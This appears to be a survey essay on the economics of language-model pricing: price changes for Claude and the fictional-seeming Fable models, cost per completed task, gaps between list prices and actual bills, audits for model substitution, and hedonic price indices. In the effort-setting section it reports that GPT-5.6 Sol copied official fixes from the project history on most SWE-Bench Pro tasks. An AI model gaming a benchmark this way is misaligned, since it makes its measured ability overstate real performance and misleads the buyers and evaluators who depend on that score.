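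In a worked example with w and s spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all three exponents equal to 1/4, φ(θ) is (3θ − 1)/2. The seller turns away the five in nine buyers with θ below 1/3, even though they would gain from buying at cost. A buyer with θ of 1/2 pays twice the serving cost per token, while the largest buyer pays only the serving cost. The upfront fee rises with θ, from 0.08 to 0.71 in units where serving a token costs 0.125. The seller's inability to control how buyers divide their tokens among tasks reduces its earnings by about 10%.

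In this model, b represents capability. Without fine-tuning, doubling b in the example improves the answers from a given number of tokens by 19%. But b isn't a benchmark score, and Bergemann and colleagues hold it fixed, leaving the case of a seller with several base models to later work. Their result is therefore more useful for explaining why price lists combine fees, allowances and token prices than for setting the price of a more capable model.

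The absence of competitors is a larger limitation. The Toulouse article, which describes later work on the same model, considers what happens when a cheap open model appears. Low-value buyers switch to it and high-value buyers stay, so the proprietary seller does best to cut its mid-range prices, where buyers are most tempted to leave or split their spending. Developers who build on these models pay a plain price per token, with no upfront fee. The article takes this as a sign that sellers are putting growth before short-term profit, though ordinary competition could produce the same prices.

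### The Claude 3.5 Haiku price rise

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku, a new version of its smallest model. The original announcement, preserved by Willison (2024), offered the model "for the same cost" as Claude 3 Haiku. Two weeks later, Claude 3.5 Haiku went on sale at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, four times its predecessor's price. Anthropic said it had raised the price "to reflect its increase in intelligence", because the model had surpassed Claude 3 Opus, its previous flagship, on many benchmarks during final testing. In *Anthropic’s new Claude 3.5 Haiku AI model is 4 times more expensive*, Disotto attributed the increase to better results than the company had expected.

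Few developers have linked a price to test results so openly, but the explanation is incomplete. Anthropic's October announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), had already reported that Haiku beat Opus on many benchmarks, while still promising the old price. Anthropic also didn't apply the same reasoning to its larger model. The announcement reports that the upgraded Sonnet rose from 33.4% to 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, where Haiku scored 40.6%, but Sonnet's price stayed the same. A higher serving cost is also an unlikely explanation, unless Anthropic had badly misjudged that cost two weeks earlier.

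The comparison with Opus also flattered Haiku, because Opus cost $15 for input and $75 for output. But few buyers would have seen Opus as their next best choice when Sonnet cost $3 and $15 and scored higher than Haiku. For simple work, the alternative was another company's small model. *Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Willison, 2024) listed OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at $0.15 and $0.60, less than a sixth of Haiku's price, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at about half the price of GPT-4o mini.

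On 3 December, Anthropic cut Haiku's price by 20%, to $0.80 and $4. It said in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that the cut was meant to make the model accessible for more uses. The same notice introduced a version that ran up to 60% faster on new Amazon chips, at the November price of $1 and $5. The cut may mean that the first price was too high, but we would need sales figures to show it. Even the reduced price was more than three times that of the old Haiku.

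### The Fable 5.2 price cut

Two years later, capability rose while prices fell. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 in September at the same base price of $10 for input and $50 for output. Fable 5.2 set new records in November and cost 20% less.

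Higher value to buyers can't explain this price cut. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's change to a software project is good enough to accept, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. If an accepted change is worth $5, the 6.3-point lead would justify a premium of about $0.32 per attempt, but Anthropic charged less per token than OpenAI.

Competition is the more obvious explanation. Anthropic priced Fable 5.1 just before Astra went on sale at the same $10 and $50. Forlini describes a price war in which customers switch readily if performance holds up, and cites a report that OpenAI's coding product Codex had been gaining ground on Anthropic's because it was cheaper. Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

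Serving cost may have fallen as well. Franzen reports that, according to Anthropic, the new models generate tokens up to 30% faster than the previous ones. If the same chips produced 30% more tokens in an hour, the cost per token would fall by about 23%, enough to cover the whole price cut. But a seller can also speed up responses by having each chip serve fewer customers at once, which raises the cost per token.

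The uniform price cut suggests a commercial decision. Anthropic reduced the prices of input, output, cached text and cache storage by the same 20%, although these use the hardware in different ways. Opus 5.5 is also 20% cheaper than Opus 5 was in August. Lower serving costs probably let Anthropic afford the cuts but wouldn't have forced it to pass on the saving, and competition gave it a reason to do so. Working out how much each factor mattered would require Anthropic's serving costs for each version, which neither Franzen nor Forlini reports.

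### Evidence from price tiers

Two decisions by one company can't show how prices behave in general. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, looks for a general pattern in 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to 2026 and in the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter in March 2026. Du divides models into three tiers and fits a curve to each in which the price falls by a constant percentage each year. The half-life is the time the fitted price takes to halve, and R² is the share of the variation in prices that the curve explains.

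| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Below $0.50 | 1.10 years | 0.192 |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 0.307 |
| Flagship | Above $5 | 3.59 years | 0.031 |

Du concludes that cheap models follow a steady decline and flagships don't. The flagship curve explains only 3% of the variation, so its half-life means very little. The other two fits are also weak.

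Du also defines the tiers partly by price, which hides declines at the top. A flagship that falls from $6 to $4 leaves its tier instead of lowering the tier's average. Du doesn't apply the price limits consistently either. The example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, and the fitted mid-tier curve starts at about $61, twelve times the tier's upper limit. Much of the contrast between tiers may therefore come from how Du sorted the models.

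Du attributes high flagship prices to a premium for reasoning models, which averaged 31.5 times the price of other models over four quarters. The ratio ranged from 0.51 to 83.3 and was lowest when the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du argues that the premium must reflect market power, since DeepSeek couldn't have sold reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. Provided DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss, its price shows that reasoning didn't have to cost $15, but not how much OpenAI was paying to serve o1.

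In a regression on 18 models, a 1% higher training cost is associated with a 0.43% higher price, so doubling the training cost is associated with a price about 35% higher. The 95% interval for that increase runs from roughly zero to 80%. The p-value is 0.050, and it rises to 0.071 with standard errors that allow for uneven scatter. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because models that cost more to train tend to be both more capable and more expensive to serve, and the regression can't separate the effects of capability and serving cost on price.

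Du also rates the 318 models by quality score relative to price. By this measure, only two are fully efficient, both priced at $0.01 per million tokens, and the typical model appears to cost 11.5 times too much. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing* rejects such ratios because they ignore the buyer's alternatives. A model that can't do the job is a poor choice even at one cent per million tokens, and a buyer who gains $50 from a solved task may reasonably pay a hundred times more for a model that scores a few points higher.

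### Charging by result

A seller paid by the token earns the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Some sellers charge for results instead. Intercom, a customer-service software company, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed the answer or left without asking for more help, so a conversation could count as resolved even if the customer had given up.

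Paying by result gives buyers little protection when a model's success rate is only slightly overstated. Suppose model B costs $0.20 per task, while model A is thought to solve 64% of tasks and charges either $0.40 per attempt or $0.625 per solved task. A's two prices are equivalent if the 64% is correct. If A solves only 60%, it is no better than B, and a buyer who pays per attempt overpays by $0.20 per task. Paying by result lowers the average bill to $0.375 per task, which removes only $0.025 of the overpayment. It protects buyers much more when a model rarely works.

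Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose payment by result to solve a different problem. A seller paid by the token can quietly answer some requests with a cheaper model, and the buyer may put the poor answers down to chance. In their theoretical contract, an automatic judge grades each answer and the buyer pays according to the grade. With two models and a pass-or-fail judge, the seller earns more by using the better model only if the payment per pass is at least

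(cost of better model − cost of cheaper model)/(pass rate of better model − pass rate of cheaper model).

If A costs the seller $0.02 more per task than B and its pass rate is four percentage points higher, the buyer must pay $0.50 per pass, or $0.32 per task on average. A smaller lead requires a higher payment. Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of the programming model CodeLlama, and the required payment was higher on a set of 974 beginner problems than on 164 harder ones because the largest model had a smaller lead on the beginner problems. The payment rose by about 15% if the buyer knew only an upper limit on the seller's costs. These are calculations from benchmark data, and Saig and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are more varied.

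Errors by the judge make the contract more expensive. The imperfect grader from the earlier example, which accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, would pass 64.4% of A's answers and 61% of B's. A's lead shrinks from 4 points to 3.4, so the payment per pass has to rise from $0.50 to $0.59. The buyer then pays about $0.38 per task, 18% more than with a perfect judge. If the tasks are so hard that a model solves only 5% of them, two thirds of the payments under this judge are for failures.

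The contract also depends on A's lead over B, which the buyer was trying to avoid relying on. A buyer who assumed the lead was at the top of the interval, 8.8 points, would offer $0.23 per pass, but if the true lead is four points, the seller would make more money by using B. If the true lead is at the bottom of the interval, B is the better model, and no payment per pass would give the seller a reason to use A.

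## Choosing a model by the cost of finished work

A buyer pays for every attempt a model makes, including failed ones, so the cost of finished work depends on how often the model fails and whether anyone notices the failures.

### Noticed and unnoticed failures

If the buyer notices every failure and can simply run the model again, then

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate.

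A model that succeeds on 80% of attempts needs 1/0.8, or 1.25, attempts on average to succeed. This is roughly the situation of a firm that asks a model for a program and already has reliable tests for it.

If the buyer doesn't notice failures, nobody retries them, and the errors do their damage later. Then

expected cost per task = cost per attempt + failure rate × cost of an error.

The cost of an error includes the damage it causes and the value of the work left undone. Suppose one model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs $0.60 and succeeds 90% of the time.

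| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed and retried | $0.125 | $0.67 |
| Unnoticed errors that cost $2 each | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Unnoticed errors that cost $5 each | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Unnoticed errors that cost $20 each | $4.10 | $2.60 |

If failed attempts can be retried freely, the cheaper model costs much less per finished task. If errors go unnoticed, the more expensive model costs less overall once an error costs more than $5, which is the $0.50 difference in cost per attempt divided by the 0.10 difference in success rate.

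If the expensive model's true success rate is 85% rather than the measured 90%, the break-even cost of an error rises to $10. A test on 100 tasks could easily miss this difference, since its standard error at 90% is three percentage points. A buyer whose errors cost $7 would choose the expensive model, expecting to pay $1.30 per task instead of the cheap model's $1.50, but would actually pay $1.65. With free retries, the same five-point overestimate raises the expensive model's cost per completed task only from $0.67 to $0.71, and the cheap model still costs less.

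Few buyers fit either formula exactly, because noticing failures usually takes work. If a person has to check every attempt, the check adds to the cost of each one. In this example, the expensive model costs less per finished task, even with retries, once a check costs more than $3.90, or about five minutes of work at $47 an hour.

### When retrying doesn't help

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the first formula to each problem separately, running a model several times to estimate its success rate. If a model never solves a problem, its cost for that problem is infinite. The paper therefore adds a human expert as an alternative, takes whichever is cheaper for each problem, and averages those costs across problems.

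On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this average was $2.03 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and $14.01 with its general model GPT-4o. An attempt by GPT-4o costs very little, so most of the $14.01 must be the expert's fee. But on two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much as OpenAI's o1. Erol and colleagues also found that asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer was rarely worth the extra cost.

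The formula assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that this doesn't hold for repeated attempts at one question. A model that averages 80% on a benchmark may solve the same four tasks out of five every time and never solve the fifth. This is a good reason not to divide by a benchmark average, but the objection applies less to Erol and colleagues' figures, since they estimate success separately for each problem.

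In that extreme case, the buyer should pass the cheap model's failures to the expensive model instead of retrying them. This costs $0.10 + 0.2 × $0.60, or $0.22 per task. If the expensive model can solve everything the cheap one can, the buyer gets the expensive model's 90% success rate for about a third of its price.

Cost per completed task can also favour a model that fails most of the time. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) compares a system that costs $0.01 per request and completes 20% of requests with one that costs $0.10 and completes 90%. The first costs $0.05 per correct result and the second about $0.11. But if a correct result is worth $1 and failed requests stay undone, the first system yields a net value of $0.19 per request and the second $0.80.

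Abbas and colleagues calculate a system's net value by subtracting the costs of model use, retries, human review and errors from the value of the completed work. They compare net value only among systems that keep the probability of a severe harm, such as a serious clinical mistake, below a fixed limit. They use this limit instead of putting a price on severe harms.

### What an error costs

Zellinger and Thomson tested the second formula on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. Three reasoning models got 2.8% to 5.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 22.0% to 30.6% for three other models. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question, yet they were the better choice on average once an error cost more than $0.14. The paper's abstract gives the break-even point as $0.01, which doesn't match the results, but most mistakes at work cost far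 more than either amount.

The paper concludes that buyers who automate meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model. Its test questions came from the part of MATH intended for training, so the models may have been trained on them. The conclusion also depends on the large gap in error rates between the models compared, and the gap between two recent models may be smaller.

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran three newer models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, each at its default effort. Sonnet 5 attempted each problem five times, and the other two models attempted each problem once.

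| Model | Correct answers | Average cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 |

Terra is the clear choice for a buyer who can check answers and retry. If errors go unnoticed, Fable is the better choice on these figures once an error costs more than $2.89. But that break-even point depends on Fable having solved just two more problems than Terra. If Terra had solved one more, it would be $5.78. The 95% intervals, 78% to 99% for Terra and 88% to 100% for Fable, overlap so much that Fable may be no more accurate than Terra on such problems, in which case it would not be worth its higher price however much an error costs.

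The buyer also has to estimate the cost of an error. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from an average malpractice payout of $500,000. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two thirds of lawsuits are over genuine errors. One wrong diagnosis in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so the hospital's expected payout per error is $500,000/1,500, or about $333. Most patients harmed by a wrong diagnosis never sue, so a hospital that chose its model by this figure would accept more errors than its patients would want.

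A model that recognises its own mistakes can reduce the cost of errors. Zellinger and Thomson also tried sending each question to a smaller model first and passing it to a large one, Qwen3, only if the smaller model was unsure. If waiting time didn't matter, using Qwen3 alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was the combination that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even when an error cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B made the most errors of the six models but was the best at judging whether its own answers were right. It also graded all the models' answers in the experiment, which may have made its self-assessment look better than it was, though Zellinger and Thomson think the effect was small.

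### List prices and actual bills

Both formulas start from the cost per attempt, which buyers often guess from the list price. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, a Stanford-led study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess by running eight models on 12 kinds of task. They compared the total bills for every pair of models on every task, 336 comparisons in all. In 32% of them, the model with the lower list price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but its total bill was 38% higher.

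In the first version of the study, from March, Chen and colleagues found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%) on nine kinds of task. They traced most of them to thinking tokens, which a reasoning model generates before its visible answer and which providers bill at the output rate. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, and both got the right answer. Including the visible text, GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens, which cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million, and Gemini generated 12,335, which cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million. When Chen and colleagues left thinking tokens out of the bills, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 of the 28 pairs. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that thinking makes up a median of 94.7% of buyers' spending on generated tokens from reasoning models.

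Which model is cheaper also depends on the task. GPT-5.2 cost less than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on AIME ($6.19 against $9.45) but more on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge ($68.67 against $41.23). Buyers therefore need to measure costs on tasks like their own.

Chen and colleagues compared bills without accounting for success rates, so a reversal in their data doesn't always mean the model with the lower list price was the worse buy. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a knowledge test, despite its lower list price. But Haiku ran without extended thinking and may have answered fewer questions correctly.

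A single trial run is a poor guide to cost. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on the same AIME problems. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times as many. In Moon's test, one of Fable's 30 attempts cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total, and the 95% interval for Fable's average cost per attempt ran from $0.11 to $0.37. An estimate of cost can be as uncertain as an estimate of capability because both can rest on too few tasks.

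Cost also depends on the effort setting the buyer chooses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings for eight models on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna cost more than four times as much without reasoning as it did at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task rather than 5.4.

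Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but some of the gain came from copying. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 75% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 16% at low effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A new software fault has no official fix to copy, so the lower figure is the better guide for a buyer who needs one fixed.

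Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a check shows that the attempt has failed. This approach only works for buyers who can detect failures. For every model and benchmark, it solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. This is expected, because the buyer can still reach the highest setting after several earlier chances to succeed. The more useful finding is that it also cost less for most of the proprietary models.

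### Rankings for a particular buyer

A buyer may also have requirements that a low price cannot offset, such as a minimum standard of safety or a maximum response time. *ML Compass* (Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing a model as an optimisation problem with such requirements as constraints. Its method condenses many test results into a few measures, estimates which combinations of capability and cost are available, and learns what users value from records of past conversations. It then removes models that fail a requirement and ranks the rest by predicted value after costs.

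In the theoretical version, the best model for a buyer just meets the required minimum on some measures and reaches the highest available level on others. On the rest, the buyer pays for improvement until any more would cost more than it is worth. Tightening one requirement can therefore lower performance on other measures, because it uses money the buyer would have spent on them.

Digalakis and colleagues applied the method to general conversation, using people's ratings of chatbots, and to health advice, using scoring rules written by physicians. In both cases, the rankings could differ substantially from rankings by capability alone. Any ranking that accounts for cost is likely to differ in this way, as in the example of the $0.10 and $0.60 models. The new ranking uses predicted value, so a stronger test would be whether buyers who followed it got better results.

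### Judging a model from a few answers

Many buyers try a few questions and form an impression of a model without ever running a formal test. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such impressions. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

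Vafa and colleagues used these data to predict which questions people would give to different models. Larger models did better on those questions when the stakes were low, but when the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident.

Two imaginary models illustrate the problem. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem will trust it with easy ones, which it gets wrong. The second model then has a higher error rate than the first, although it can answer every question the first one can.

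The models in the study are long out of date, so its comparison of sizes is of little use for judging current ones. Sun and colleagues add that even a buyer who can see that a high-effort answer is right can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. They compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, a service that customers can't be sure they needed even after receiving it.

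A single failure is also weak evidence that a buyer should change a model's effort setting, because the failure may be due to chance. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each task only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that chance could produce about as many reversals.

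### Checking which model is answering

A buyer's calculation holds only if the provider serves the model that the buyer tested. Several companies often sell access to the same open model, and each can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model or a quantised version, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely. If quantisation lowered the success rate of the expensive model in the example from 90% to 85%, the break-even cost of an error would double. Payment by result would cover part of the loss, and the buyer can also test for substitution.

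Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and compare the answers position by position. If two answers from the same source agree at more positions than two answers from different sources, the service may be running something other than that model. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, repeating the comparison each time, to find out how large a difference chance could produce.

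With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false positive rate of 5%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) The test was much weaker at detecting 16-bit models, the mildest quantisation that Gao and colleagues tried.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine providers that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of the models Meta had published; chance alone would explain only one or two. Some differed more than an entirely different model would have. This is strong evidence that many customers weren't getting the model as published, but weaker evidence of poor quality, since a watermark or a faulty setting also changes the wording of answers, sometimes without making them less useful.

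Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could escape detection. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and the provider can instruct the model to give a false name. In earlier work, programs that identify a model by its writing style told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but Cai and colleagues found that they did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised version. With smaller models, the equality test usually detected quantisation in only about 5% of trials, no more than its false positive rate.

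A provider can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some requests. It can also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model, so a buyer should test with prompts that resemble its ordinary work. Cai and colleagues found more reliable evidence in the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, but in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic, didn't disclose them. Secure hardware that certifies which model is running could give stronger assurance, but providers would have to install it.

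Later tests address some of these gaps. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates about 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model and checks where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for resellers that also estimates what share of requests goes to a substitute. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) extends auditing to the effort setting, where a provider could charge for more reasoning than it delivers.

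Buyers of proprietary models have no trusted copy to compare with, but they can save answers while testing the model and later run the equality test against those answers to see whether the service has changed. Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than $1 each, but they don't show whether a changed service is worse. To find that out, the buyer has to measure the success rate again. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 680 tasks in each round, or fewer if the buyer reuses the same tasks and compares the two results for each task.

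## Measuring how prices change at constant capability

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September at the same base price as the weaker Fable 5, so customers got a better model for the same money. Anyone who tracks AI prices has to decide how to count such improvements. Recent estimates of how fast prices fall range from 7% to 92% a year, depending on the method.

Statistical agencies need a good estimate of how prices change at constant capability because they divide spending by a price index to work out how much an economy produces. Suppose customers spend 50% more on AI this year than last year. They bought 61% more AI if prices fell by 7%, but 150% more if prices fell by 40%. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the prices of existing software products in its consumer price index and doesn't use regression to adjust for quality.

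Competition authorities watch prices for signs of rivalry. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. An authority that looked only at the price of each existing model would miss much of how those newcomers benefited customers. Budget planners want to know what the same work will cost next year.

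### Three ways to follow a price

Suppose a market has two models in its first year, and two others replace them in the second. Each model's price stays the same while it is on sale.

| Model | On sale | Price per million tokens | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First year | $1 | 0 |
| B | First year | $2 | 4 |
| C | Second year | $1 | 3 |
| D | Second year | $2 | 7 |

A matched-model index tracks each model's price from month to month and averages the changes. It shows no fall in prices here. A new model enters the comparison only in its second month, so the index leaves out the improvement that came with the model's launch.

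The threshold method finds the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. For a capability of 3, the price falls by half, from $2 for B to $1 for C. For a capability of 4, the price doesn't fall, because C scores below 4 and D costs as much as B did.

A hedonic index uses every model, starting from the relation between price and capability among models on sale at the same time. In both years, the price doubles with every four additional points of capability. At the same price, the new models are three points better than the old ones. Three points correspond to three quarters of a doubling, so the price at constant capability has fallen by 1 − 2^(−0.75), or 41%.

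Economists built the first hedonic price indices for computers from characteristics such as clock speed and memory, which anyone can look up. For language models, they have to use an estimate of capability, and any error in the estimate carries over into the index.

### Zhu's index

Zhu matched 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers to the capability scale described earlier, which was fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Most of the prices came from archived web pages. Each price combines the model's input and output prices in a three-to-one ratio. Only 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate, and most of the comparisons use 496 of them.

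The regression is

log p = α + βθ + δₜ + ε,

where p is the price of a model in month t, θ is its capability, and ε is the part of the price that the regression leaves unexplained. The gradient β measures how much more a more capable model costs. The month effect δₜ measures how high prices are in month t for models of equal capability, so the changes in δₜ form the index. Zhu fits the regression to 13 months of data, takes the change between the last two months, moves the window forward by a month, and chains the results. This allows the gradient to change over time.

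If the logarithm of a price falls by x in a year, the price falls by 1 − e^(−x). From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, or 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89 (10% to 59%). Over the whole 18 months, the matched-model index fell by about 10% and the hedonic index by about 53%.

The regression also shows where the fall came from. In each window,

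change in the index = change in the average log price − β × change in average capability.

The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the whole period, which at the estimated gradients corresponds to a rise in log price of 0.58 a year. The index therefore fell by 0.58 − 0.07, or 0.51, a year. The fall came from much better models rather than a lower average price per token.

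Most of the index's fall happened in a few steps. February and September 2025 account for half of it, though the prices of existing models barely moved in either month. GPT-5 nano, a cheap new model, accounts for 43% of the September step. The index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026, so the annual rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

The first version of the study, which ran to August 2026, reported a rate of 0.73. Zhu took the August prices from current web pages instead of archived ones, and nearly all the listings changed when the source did. Among 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu therefore ended the study period in July, a decision made after seeing the August result and one that broke a rule set in advance. The correction was probably right, but it shows that one month of unsuitable data can substantially change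 the estimated rate.

The index also covers only list prices and gives every listing the same weight, regardless of how much the model is used. In a check on 56 models with usage data for 2025, weighting by tokens increased the annual fall in the log price index from 1.94 to 3.07. Those models are too few and too unusual to be used to correct the main result, but the check suggests that customers moved to better-value models faster than the unweighted index implies.

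### Error in the capability estimates

Zhu's regression treats estimates of each model's capability as exact. The standard error is 0.135 for the median model and ranges from 0.033 to 3.337. Random errors in these estimates usually make the estimated effect of capability on price too small. The regression then adjusts too little for improvements in capability and understates the fall in price at constant capability. Zhu compares three ways of handling the problem.

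The method Zhu chose in advance uses plausible values. A program draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range that fits its test scores, calculates the index for each draw, and combines the results, so the interval reflects uncertainty about capability. But the draws don't take prices into account, so they add noise unrelated to price and weaken the gradient, typically to 61% of its value without them. Zhu's main figure of 0.51 is therefore probably too low, if the benchmarks are sound.

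Using each point estimate as if it were exact gives 0.89.

Regression calibration moves each estimate towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month. It keeps a share

λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

of the distance from that average, where s is the model's standard error and τ² is the estimated variance of true capability among such models, here 0.275. A model with a standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the average, while one with a standard error of 0.5 keeps only 52%. This method gives 0.75, or between 0.63 and 0.79 if the average is calculated in other ways.

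Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data. Calibration should normally raise the gradient, because it undoes the blurring. Here the median gradient fell from 1.00 with the point estimates to 0.82 with calibration, which suggests that the errors aren't as random as the method assumes. The choice matters a great deal to a statistical agency, because it changes the estimated annual fall in price from 40% to 59% with the same prices and test scores.

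### The same ranking with different distances

Zhu refitted the scale without the six of its ten linking benchmarks that had shown signs of contamination, and calculated the index again.

| Treatment of error | Annual log fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual log fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (-0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (-0.001 to 0.71) |
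| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The rankings with and without the six benchmarks were almost identical. Yet the rate fell by 0.40 with regression calibration and by 0.51 with the point estimates, and the intervals for both changes exclude zero. With plausible values it fell by 0.17, which could be due to chance.

The four imaginary models show how this can happen. Suppose that removing some benchmarks changes B's capability from 4 to 8 and D's from 7 to 11, while A stays at 0 and C at 3. The order is still A, C, B, D, but a doubling of the price now goes with eight points instead of four. The new models are still three points better than the old ones at the same price, but those three points now correspond to three eighths of a doubling instead of three quarters. The estimated fall in price drops from 41% to 23%, although the models' prices and ranks are unchanged.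 Halving the new models' three-point lead would have had the same effect, because the estimate depends only on the ratio of that lead to the number of points per doubling.

With point estimates, removing the six benchmarks from Zhu's data left the gain in average capability about the same (1.48 standard deviations before, 1.55 after) but cut the median gradient from 1.00 to 0.48. The gradient changes less with plausible values because they had already weakened it.

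The lower rates show how much the index depends on the suspect benchmarks, but they can't confirm that those benchmarks were contaminated, because the list came from Zhu's own audit. Without the six, the central estimates are still about five times the matched-model rate, but the difference from that rate isn't clearly more than chance under any of the three treatments. The evidence that capability became cheaper faster than price lists show is fairly good if one trusts all ten benchmarks, but otherwise only suggestive.

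### How closely price follows capability

The gradient also shows how much more companies charge for better models. The average model on sale improved by about one standard deviation of capability in a year. With the point estimates, a model that much better cost about 3.5 times as much in the 13 months to February 2025, but 1.9 times as much in the 13 months to July 2026. With plausible values, the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.6.

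This apparent good news for buyers also depends on the six suspect benchmarks. Without them, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.6. The estimates for the latest period agree much better than those for the earliest, so a ratio of 1.6 to 1.9 reasonably describes recent list prices, but the change over time is uncertain.

A seller shouldn't treat this ratio as the value of a better model, because it describes the whole market and may partly reflect the higher cost of running more capable models.

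### Faster falls at the cheapest end

Other researchers have found much faster declines by tracking the lowest price of reaching a given score. In an early study from Epoch AI, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Adamczewski (2025) found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of matching GPT-4 fell by a factor of 40 a year.

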